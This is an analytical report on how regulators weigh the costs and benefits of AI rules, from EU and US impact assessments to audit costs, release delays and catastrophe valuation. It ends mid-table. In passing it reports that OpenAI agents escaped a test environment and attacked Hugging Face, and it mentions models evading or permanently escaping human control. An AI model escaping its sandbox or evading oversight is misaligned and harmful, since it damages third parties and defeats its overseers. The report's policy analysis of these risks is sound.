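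Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving the restricted customers must get a licence by 17 February, 90 days after the rule takes effect. That would give BIS about four weeks to act on the comments before the licensing deadline. The comments could still improve a later version of the rule, but many companies will have paid for lawyers, customer checks and new contracts by then.

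The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Nobody had enforced that control, so removing it probably changed little. But it was the part of American export law aimed most directly at frontier models, and BIS created and removed it without publishing an estimate of its value.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission published a much fuller analysis with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's strictest duties were for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control medical devices. The Commission compared five options:

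- a voluntary labelling scheme
- separate rules for particular sectors
- binding rules for high-risk systems only
- the same binding rules, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems
- binding rules for all AI

It chose the fourth.

The Commission based its cost estimates on an average high-risk system worth €170,000. The supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 to prove that it had met them. Together these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A company using the system might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff to oversee it. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk.

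The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act described the benefits mostly in words: fewer injuries and violations of fundamental rights, more public trust, and one set of rules for the whole European market. It did not estimate how many wrongful rejections or injuries the Act would prevent, so readers could not calculate net benefits for any of the five options.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first draft of the AI assessment a negative opinion in December 2020. The Commission had to revise the draft before it could proceed, and did so substantially. The Board gave a positive opinion in March 2021, a month before publication.

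The cost figures remained controversial. Researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had estimated for the Commission that full compliance would cost about €29,000 a year per AI system, and that a company without a quality management system (documented procedures for checking its products) might spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, used the CEPS work to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years.

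CEPS researchers replied that this figure misused their work. They said the high-risk duties would cover only a small share of AI systems, and many companies already did part of what the Act required. The estimated cost depends heavily on this baseline of existing practice. An average of €6,000 to €7,000 is a poor estimate both for a medical device maker that already has a quality management system, which might pay very little extra, and for a start-up without one, which could pay more than its first product earns.

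These figures reveal little about frontier developers because the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added those duties during negotiations. Under the final Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

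The Parliament and the Council do not appear to have published an impact assessment of these additions. Under a 2016 agreement with the Commission, they assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". The Commission analysed in some detail what the Act would cost for a €170,000 system, but nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis for models that cost hundreds of times more to train.

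In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk duties and simplify others. It published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, saying the changes were targeted and technical. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board therefore had no impact assessment to review. The Commission estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

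If the high-risk duties prevent harm, delaying them allows some of that harm to happen. The Commission had never put a money value on the harm, so it could not subtract it from those savings.

### California's automated-decision rules

California's privacy agency wrote its rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. The rules could cover a bank that uses a simple scoring program, but a developer would not fall under them merely for training a frontier model. The agency's analysis is still useful here because it put dollar values on some benefits.

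California requires a detailed economic assessment when a regulation's effects reach $50 million in a year. The agency's 2024 assessment covered automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits together. The agency estimated that the package would directly cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year and would prevent cybercrime losses of $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66 billion in 2036.

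The cybercrime estimate has little to do with automated decisions. A cybersecurity audit may well prevent some thefts of customer data, but telling job applicants that software will screen them does not. The agency described the benefits of such notices, such as privacy and fairer treatment, without giving them a comparable money value. Anyone who looked only at the total could conclude that the benefits of the automated-decision rules exceeded their costs, even though almost all of the measured benefit came from other parts of the package.

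Business groups argued that the agency had underestimated their costs, while consumer and labour groups opposed weakening the rules. In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, partly by covering software only when it replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. According to the news site CalMatters, agency staff estimated that the revision cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempted about 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered. The agency adopted the final rules that July.

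The revision appears to save $691 million in the first year, but it also removes protection from some people. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original rules would have prevented 10,000 unfair rejections a year and the narrower rules prevent 2,000. The saving is then worthwhile only if preventing the other 8,000 rejections in the first year is worth less than $691 million, or about $86,000 each. The agency may have made the right choice, but its published cost figures are not enough to determine that.

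### Which effects had a price

| Rule | Effects with a number | Effects described in words, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal on cloud customers (January 2024) | Cloud companies' compliance costs | Security benefits |
| US proposal on developer reports (September 2024) | 5,000 staff hours a year | Risk of leaks; value of the information to the government |
| US AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | No official estimate in the public debate | Lost sales; diplomatic damage; security benefits |
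| US licence policy for H200-class chips (January 2026) | OMB classed it as "not significant" | Value of sales; security costs |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | None in the official summary | Lost business; customer checks; less Chinese access to computing power |
| EU AI Act proposal (2021) | Compliance, verification and oversight costs for high-risk systems | Safety, rights and trust |
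| EU duties on general-purpose models (2024) | No separate assessment found | Costs to developers; risks avoided |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI (2025) | Administrative savings | Protection lost through delay |
| California automated-decision rules (2024–2025) | Compliance costs; cybercrime avoided by the wider package | Privacy and fairer decisions |

Officials usually estimated what companies would spend on paperwork and compliance, because they could multiply hours by wages. The only large monetary estimate of avoided harm is California's for cybercrime, a familiar crime with many past victims. For the rules closest to frontier development, the table contains no official estimate of the benefit of preventing a disaster or the cost of delaying a useful model. These are probably the largest effects of such rules and the main reasons people disagree about them.

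## Setting the baseline and estimating the costs

### The problem a rule would correct

An impact analysis should start by explaining why companies will not solve the problem without a rule. Showing that some AI models are dangerous isn't enough, because a developer whose product caused a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits, so it already has some reason to be careful. The analyst has to show that this reason is too weak, a situation economists call a market failure.

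One cause is that much of the harm would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying the first $20 billion of damages, the safeguard would save it only $20 million in expected damages, so it has a financial reason not to buy it.

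Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspections, describes how this puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because careless ones can make similar claims about safety while spending less on it. Customers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay extra for the careful company's product.

Competition discourages longer testing, because a company that spends an extra month on it may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Its safety staff may also face pressure to approve a release early. Every developer might prefer that they all test for the extra month, but none wants to be the only one. A rule requiring the testing removes this disadvantage among the companies it covers.

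The diagnosis determines which alternatives the analyst should compare. A reporting duty helps with hidden information but does not make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, while stricter liability makes the developer pay but does not help with hidden information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a trade between the two, in which developers that opt in to private certification would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. An analyst would have to ask whether the certifiers' inspections add more caution than the legal protection removes.

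In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that regulators should correct only demonstrated market failures, and that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already cover most harms from AI. This seems right for many everyday harms but is less convincing for catastrophes, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and a bankrupt company cannot pay for it. Existing law can also hinder safety work. Ball notes that developers who share safety information with each other risk breaking antitrust law, so they may need a government body or a private overseer as a go-between.

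### What developers already do

The baseline for a federal rule includes existing state laws on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act in late 2025, and Illinois followed with its own law in mid-2026. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, all three require developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, and Illinois also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. The table compares these laws with the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The details on California and New York come mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

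| Duty in the FRONTIER Act | Existing state duty | What the federal duty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Similar duties in all three states | Federal minimum contents |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | New York: 72 hours. California: 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A wider definition of an incident than California's |
| Register with the government | New York | A second registration |
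| Undergo a yearly outside audit | Illinois | Little, for developers that Illinois covers |
| Retain an independent verification organisation | Apparently none | Nearly the whole cost and benefit |

The EU's requirements for developers of the largest general-purpose models belong in the baseline too. For developers that already meet them, an American rule requiring the same safety tests would add almost no testing cost. It might still add a benefit, since the reports that the EU requires do not go to the U.S. government.

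Reporting duties with similar wording can cover different incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this did not trigger a mandatory report in California, whose law defines critical incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if no one is hurt, so it would arguably have covered the attack. An analyst who treated the two duties as the same would miss both the extra reports under the House text and their value.

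The laws also cover different companies. California's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers is $50 million. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that also met the bill's spending test could therefore be exempt from California's heavier duties but subject to the federal ones, and most of its federal compliance costs would be new.

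Applied to the biggest developers, a new rule may add little cost and little benefit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the California law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify recent and pending state laws. If Congress adopted it and left the state laws in place, developers could comply with little new work, and the public would gain little protection beyond coverage of developers that the states had missed.

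A company may publish a good framework and not follow it, in which case an enforced rule adds both costs and benefits. The baseline should therefore describe what companies actually do, which an analyst can learn only from inspections, internal records or employees.

### How preemption and weaker promises change the result

A federal law may also override state laws that are part of the baseline. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the federal law overrides (or preempts) them, the analyst must subtract the benefits and costs they would have had.

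Suppose, using invented figures, that the state laws prevent $200 million of expected harm a year and cost developers $30 million. A federal rule on its own would prevent $250 million and cost $50 million, and a weaker federal rule would prevent $120 million and cost $20 million. The table shows the change from the baseline, in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
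|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule replaces the state laws | +50 | +20 | +30 |
| Same, but the analyst forgets the state laws | +250 | +50 | +200 |
| Both apply, with $10 million of duplicate work | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| Weaker federal rule replaces the state laws | −80 | −10 | −70 |

The last row is the most worrying because the weaker rule appears to have net benefits of $100 million when measured against a world with no state laws, but it actually leaves the public worse off by $70 million. OIRA's instruction to compare the first implementing rule with a world without the statute should prevent this error, because the state laws would still be in force in that world. An agency that treated preemption as already settled would make the error.

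Trahan's revised version would keep stricter state laws in force, which would rule out the case in the last row but might leave some duplicate work. The broader Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Under such a clause, the analyst would need one baseline for those three years and another for the period afterward.

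The state laws may also change. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and any law that a court strikes down drops out of the baseline. But Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues suggest that states may therefore move faster than Congress. Party is an imperfect guide to who supports these laws. A Republican sponsored Utah's frontier AI bill, which died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", and Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the sponsor plans to bring it back.

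Voluntary practice is even less certain. If developers would keep their current safeguards for ten years without a rule, requiring those safeguards achieves almost nothing. If competition would weaken the safeguards, the rule's benefit is the caution it preserves, and its cost is the money companies would have saved by cutting back. Nobody can observe which would have happened. The 2003 Circular A-4 advises agencies to consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice matters, as it does for frontier AI. An agency could show results for one baseline in which state laws and voluntary promises both hold, one in which state laws are preempted, and one in which the promises weaken over, say, three years.

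### Compliance work

Officials usually estimate compliance costs by multiplying hours, wages and the number of companies, and each of these inputs can be wrong. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines California's estimate for a privacy risk assessment, which assumed 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. At $148 an hour, the going rate for an outside cybersecurity consultant, the same work would cost $17,760.

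For frontier developers, the number of hours is the harder part to estimate. When the Commerce Department estimated 333 hours a year per company for its proposed developer reports, several trade groups objected that the figure was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. He doesn't run a frontier lab, so this is hardly expert evidence, but even his upper figure comes to only about $12 million a year for 15 companies. Rinehart also used three AI chatbots to estimate the hours, and got 280, 380 and 1,140 for the first year. He treats these results as a rough sign that official figures may be too low. They are weak support for that conclusion because they vary fourfold and one is below the official number.

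Some recent papers repeat larger European figures that analysts should use carefully. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17 per cent of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives the same figures and traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 analysis by Laurer and colleagues. Like the Commission's own figures, that analysis predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Applying the percentage to a frontier developer would also be a mistake. A company that spends $1 billion on a model does not need $170 million of documentation, because much of the paperwork is the same for a large model as for a small one.

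Good estimates of what frontier audits cost are scarce, so this one is rough. AVERI, a new non-profit that promotes such audits but does not carry them out, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per employee per year. At this rate, a verification organisation with 20 people working on one developer would cost around $9.3 million a year, and five such developers would pay $46 million a year in total. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years need a verification organisation, so the fee would be less than 0.3 per cent of their yearly AI spending. The team size is a guess, and auditors with rare technical skills may charge more than a non-profit pays.

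An audit's cost depends heavily on how thorough it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and predicts higher costs at each successive level because auditors take less on trust. The one outside investigation at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack was a cheap review. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days on it, which would cost roughly $36,000 at AVERI's rate. But the researchers could address only seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. An agency that bases its cost estimate on this review should not claim the benefits of a more thorough one.

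It may be possible to make audits somewhat cheaper without losing quality. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with small neural networks and varied how much of the audited model's internals the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing capacity it had. Questions and computing capacity mattered more than access for measuring unfair treatment of groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for a different one. For detecting lies, most of the improvement came from the first step of access to the model's internals. So for some purposes, an auditor can ask more questions instead of demanding access that could expose trade secrets. Two of the three experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results don't show exactly what a frontier audit would cost.

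The first audits will probably cost more than later ones because there are few qualified auditors. An earlier draft of the California law required yearly audits but delayed their start to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A quick federal deadline could raise fees or push companies towards less competent auditors.

Developers hold most of the data on these costs and have a reason to exaggerate them before a rule is final. An agency that wants the rule may be inclined to underestimate them. One useful check is to compare what a company tells the agency with what it tells the public. If a developer advertises a rigorous safety programme but claims that a rule requiring one would be ruinous, the agency has reason to question at least one of those statements. Payroll records are a more independent source. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance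 in the United States* uses data on occupations and their tasks to estimate how much of a company's wage bill goes to compliance work. This method cannot easily separate the cost of one rule from that of another, but it does not rely on forecasts.

Cost estimates should also exclude fines and include the effort companies spend on avoiding a rule, two adjustments that are easy to miss. Fines, which under the FRONTIER Act can reach $1 million per violation per day for most duties, are not in themselves a cost to society, because the government receives what the company pays. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that expensive duties and heavy penalties together encourage companies to follow the letter of the law while avoiding its purpose. For instance, a developer might redesign a training run to finish just under 10^26 operations, which would reduce its compliance costs but waste engineering time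 and remove the benefit the agency expected.

### Delayed releases

Delay can cost far more than paperwork, and its cost is easier to exaggerate. In May 2026 Anthropic stated that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, which is about $3.9 billion every 30 days ($47 billion × 30 ÷ 365). An opponent of a 30-day testing period might present that $3.9 billion as the cost of the rule for one company.

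A company can keep selling its existing models while it tests a new one, so it loses at most the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in. The cost to society differs from this loss because some of those sales go to a rival, which hurts the company but leaves most customers nearly as well off. Other customers buy a month later. The company also saves the cost of running the model for customers it doesn't yet have.

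Revenue can also understate a tool's value because it leaves out what users gain above the price they pay. A programmer who pays $200 a month for a tool that saves $1,000 of work each month gains $800, which the developer's accounts don't include.

To see how these corrections interact, suppose that:

- the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, or $386 million over the 30 days
- half of this would go to rivals or arrive a month later with little harm, which leaves $193 million
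- running costs would have taken half of the remaining revenue, so the developer loses about $97 million
- users' gains above the price would have been three times the lost sales, or $579 million

The total is about $680 million, roughly a sixth of the headline figure. But if users' gains were twenty times the lost sales, the total would be almost $4 billion, slightly more than the headline figure. The estimate therefore depends mostly on users' gains, which are assumed, and much less on revenue, the only figure here that is not an assumption.

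Economists can estimate users' gains by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a month, or by observing how demand responds to price. Surveys work poorly for a product that nobody has tried. Developers have much better evidence in their usage logs and sales records, but they have little reason to disclose that customers switched to an old model without much trouble. Staged releases could provide some of the missing evidence, because when some organisations get a model weeks before others, researchers can compare how much work each group completes. The comparison would be biased if officials or developers chose the early users because they had the most to gain, so random selection among qualified applicants would be better.

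The baseline also matters for delay. If a developer would have tested for three weeks anyway, a 30-day requirement adds nine days. Any time a developer already gives officials under the voluntary federal testing scheme counts towards the baseline too. An agency should also work out whether the delay happens once or accumulates. The delay to users stays constant if developers can build the next model while officials test the current one, but it grows with every generation if each project has to wait for the previous approval.

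The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no routine waiting period, so its main source of delay is the emergency order. Such an order can also cover models already in use, so a company's full revenue is a more reasonable starting point. If a 45-day provisional order shut down every product of a company with $47 billion of annual revenue, sales would fall by $5.8 billion. If the chance of such an order is 2 per cent a year, which is another invented number, the expected loss of revenue is $116 million a year, before any of the corrections above.

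Even this may overstate what the power adds. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Without the bill, they might use an export letter, as they did with Anthropic in June, or an informal request. An order with an expedited hearing and a fixed expiry date could be shorter than the restriction it replaces. But officials with a clear legal power may use it more often.

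### Smaller firms and lost innovation

Part of a rule's cost may be the products and companies that it prevents. ICLE argues that legal review and documentation are fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more customers than a small one can. Spending $2 million on this work is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but might stop a start-up from training its first large model.

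The general evidence partly supports this. Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of spending that goes to compliance rises with the size of a workplace, peaks at about 500 employees and then falls. The relative burden is therefore heaviest on medium-sized workplaces, not the smallest, plausibly because many laws exempt small companies. For frontier AI, this suggests paying most attention to the burden on challengers just big enough for the rules to cover.

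The FRONTIER Act's size tests protect most start-ups from its expensive duties, but they also create a jump in costs at $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A company near that line might postpone a project to stay below it. Ball warns of a related problem, that a fixed threshold for models that covers only the leaders today will eventually cover ordinary developers as the frontier advances. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds, so how much this costs smaller firms depends on whether officials act in time.

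Analysts normally estimate the losses from projects that a rule deters by comparing the number of new firms, investment or product launches before and after a similar rule, preferably using a country without that rule as a control. Investors and founders know something about the projects they abandoned, but they may blame regulation for a project that had other problems. Projects that nobody seriously considered leave no records. Agencies will probably leave the cost out because they cannot measure it, while opponents of the rule offer very large estimates.

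Two commonly cited figures cannot serve as estimates for a frontier rule. CCIA, a technology trade association, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Tax revenue is also a transfer from taxpayers, so it is at best an indirect sign of economic gains. ICLE cites a 2022 estimate by another think tank that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, but privacy laws affect a huge number of businesses, whereas frontier AI laws affect perhaps a dozen or two.

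### Movement of development abroad

A developer might respond to a strict rule by training its models in another country. To estimate how likely this is, an analyst would compare the cost of compliance with the cost of moving, including staff, electricity, data centres and access to chips. Companies hold nearly all of this information. They can also threaten to leave without committing to anything, so agencies should give more weight to signed leases and power contracts than to statements in public comments. Agencies could also underestimate relocation, because a company can keep its headquarters in California while quietly putting its next data centre somewhere else.

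Whether a developer gains by moving abroad depends on what triggers the rule. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that operates in American interstate or foreign commerce and has trained a large enough model. A developer that moved its training to Canada would still be covered if it sold to Americans. It could escape only by giving up the American market, which would cost much more than an audit. Moving to Europe would not help much either, because the EU imposes its own duties. But a company could avoid a rule on the physical security of American data centres by building elsewhere, and still serve the same customers.

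Foreign competitors may be a bigger concern than departing American companies. If a rule delays American models or raises their price, some customers will switch to foreign ones. The United States then loses income, though users lose less than they would without a substitute. The rule also prevents less harm than planned if the foreign developer is less careful. An analyst should therefore count this switching as both an added cost and a reduction in the rule's benefit.

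### Is lost innovation the largest cost?

The best argument for thinking so starts from how gains from technology build up. Suppose AI would add $100 billion to the economy's yearly output in the first year, $200 billion in the second, and so on. A rule that delayed this growth by one month would cost about $8.3 billion every year for as long as the growth continued, about 180 times the $46 million for the five audit teams above. Some of the lost output might be medical research, in which case the delay would also lead to deaths.

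A mistake of this kind could also last, because a bad rule stays in force until officials notice and act, whereas customers stop buying a bad product. The people who would have benefited from a product that the rule blocked don't know that they lost anything, so they don't complain. ICLE concludes that government should usually wait and gather evidence before it regulates. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial space travel, which barred regulators from setting safety rules for passengers until 2023 unless a serious accident happened. The industry grew, and regulators now have flight data to base their rules on.

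The main weakness of this argument is that it shows a month's delay in AI progress would be very expensive, but not that a given rule would cause one. A fee of 0.3 per cent of AI spending is unlikely to set back the whole field by a month. Even people who worry about overregulation accept some frontier rules. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes this fast. Some rules may speed up adoption. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that businesses hold back because they can't judge the safety of AI products and because some insurers exclude AI-related harm, and that credible audits would help with both problems.

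The space-travel precedent also supports ICLE's case less than it seems to. Passengers had to receive written warnings and give informed consent, and the government kept its power to license launches and protect the general public. The people most at risk from a frontier AI disaster have not consented to that risk. Waiting preserves the option to write a better rule later, but an irreversible catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Without reporting duties, the government may also not learn much while it waits.

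For reporting duties and audits, the reply seems stronger, and lost innovation is probably modest unless the rule covers many smaller firms. For mandatory approval before release, or emergency orders that officials use freely, the original argument is much harder to dismiss, and lost innovation could well exceed all the other costs combined. Each extra day of delay could cost more than a year of audits, so an agency proposing such a rule should explain how many days it expects to add to each release and why.

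## Estimating the benefits when harms are rare or unprecedented

A safety rule's expected benefit is the chance of a harm without the rule, multiplied by the size of that harm and the share of it that the rule would prevent. As an invented example, suppose a cyberattack costing $20 billion has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, and an audit rule would prevent one such attack in ten. The rule's expected benefit is then $10 million a year (0.005 × $20 billion × 0.1).

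Errors in these numbers multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true benefit could be anywhere from about $370,000 to $270 million. The earlier rough estimate of $46 million a year for five audit teams falls well inside that range, so the agency could not tell whether the audits were worth the money. The agency would also have to repeat the calculation for each kind of harm, because a rule that stops thieves from copying model weights may do nothing about a model that evades its developer's control.

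### The chance of a harm

Past events give the best estimate when there are enough of them. Shulman and Thornley use Covid-19 as an example in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth about $32 billion a year.

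Frontier AI is too new for this method. If four years pass without a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it, that record would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to 53 per cent.

Analysts can learn more from smaller incidents because they happen more often. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a developer's own agents can escape a test and damage another company. But an analyst with only that one event in one year could not rule out an average rate as low as one every 40 years or as high as five a year. The number of incidents per thousand tests would be more useful, since developers may run many more tests next year, but outsiders rarely know how many tests were run. Counts also depend on disclosure, so a broader reporting duty than California's could make incidents look more common even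 if nothing became more dangerous.

The cost of the attack would include investigation, repairs and lost business, and the companies hold most of those figures. Even from a full account, an analyst would learn little about the chance of an attack a thousand times as destructive. Estimating that chance would require knowing how often small failures grow into large ones.

A capability test can show that a model writes working attack code, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how many people would try to use it, whether they could get access, and whether existing defences would stop them. Test results are most useful for comparing models. If a new model completes twice as many simulated attacks as the last one, the agency has a reason to raise its estimate of the risk, though not necessarily to double it.

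For the rest, agencies must rely on expert judgement. In a structured exercise, experts answer separately and give ranges, and the organisers test the experts' accuracy on questions with known answers. The best-known figures for AI come from looser surveys. In one, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on answers to an earlier survey.

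An agency also needs an annual probability, while most published estimates cover a century or have no clear end date. Shulman and Thornley convert long-term estimates by assuming that the risk is the same every decade. This turns the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century into about 1 per cent per decade. They accept that the real risk may be lower this decade than later. In that case, their method would overstate the risk during the life of a rule that officials expect to replace in five years.

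Estimates for other disasters suggest how precise an estimate for frontier AI can be. Shulman and Thornley cite one that puts the chance of a war between the United States and Russia starting from a Cuban-Missile-Crisis-type scenario at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, even though experts have studied the danger for decades and its near misses are well documented. An estimate for frontier AI with a much narrower range would be hard to believe.

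### Size and prevention

Comparisons with past events are more useful for estimating the size of a harm than its probability. If a criminal used AI to make a virus, the resulting pandemic could cost as much as a natural one, so Covid-19 is a reasonable starting point for estimating the damage. No past event is a good comparison for a highly capable model permanently escaping human control.

The share of harm that a rule prevents may be the hardest number to estimate. A reporting requirement prevents harm only if someone acts on the reports. An audit prevents a disaster only if the auditors find the fault, the developer fixes it, and the developer would not have found it anyway. If the probabilities of these three conditions are 50, 80 and 50 per cent, the audit prevents a fifth of the expected harm.

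Some evidence from other fields suggests that inspections change behaviour. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, compared companies that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with similar companies it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected companies relative to the others. This supports the general idea of outside inspection, but the 9.4 per cent figure should not be used directly in an estimate for frontier AI, because AI auditors, unlike workplace inspectors, are still working out what to look for.

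### Putting a price on deaths

Analysts multiply the number of deaths a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from surveys or from behaviour, such as what people pay for smoke alarms. American agencies rely mainly on wages. If workers in a slightly more dangerous job earn more than similar workers in safer jobs, the difference measures how much money they want for taking the extra risk.

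The Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At the main figure, preventing 50 deaths is worth $590 million. The FRONTIER Act's two thresholds for a catastrophe, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage, therefore have roughly similar monetary values.

This method works reasonably well for car crashes but has several problems with catastrophes. The wage studies measure small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. A value of $10 million implies that a person would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk, which is plausible. It also implies that they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, which is more than US GDP per person, and $5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 risk. Almost nobody has $5 million, so simple multiplication must overstate what people can pay to avoid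 very large risks.

In another respect, the method understates the loss. Hospitals, farms and governments keep working when people die in separate accidents, but a disaster that killed half the population would destroy much of what the survivors depend on. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman needed a figure for "the value of statistical civilization as we know it". He thought the usual value of a life might be much too small for this purpose, and hoped at most to estimate the figure within a factor of about ten.

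Harms to future generations are also hard to value, because people who do not exist yet have no wages to study. An analyst can leave them out, or assign them a value and then decide how much to discount it. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, recommended a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms. Analysts discount partly because money invested today will buy more later, and that reason does not apply to a loss such as the extinction of a species. However, a zero rate can encourage governments to postpone protection, since the same money, if invested, could always buy more protection next year. The 2003 Circular A-4 does not permit a zero rate.

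### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) largely avoids the dispute over future generations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking how much a selfish person would spend to avoid being killed by AI. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

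In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a dangerous period of ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. More spending lowers the risk, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and some of the risk remains however much people spend. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected life. At that point:

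s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing risk. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The remaining risk is δ, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of current consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for V (about $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). Their product, the right side of the equation, is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend nearly 1.8 per cent of its income on reducing the risk.

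This shortcut ignores that η and δ change as spending rises, so Jones also solves the full model. His baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which spending could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
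|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
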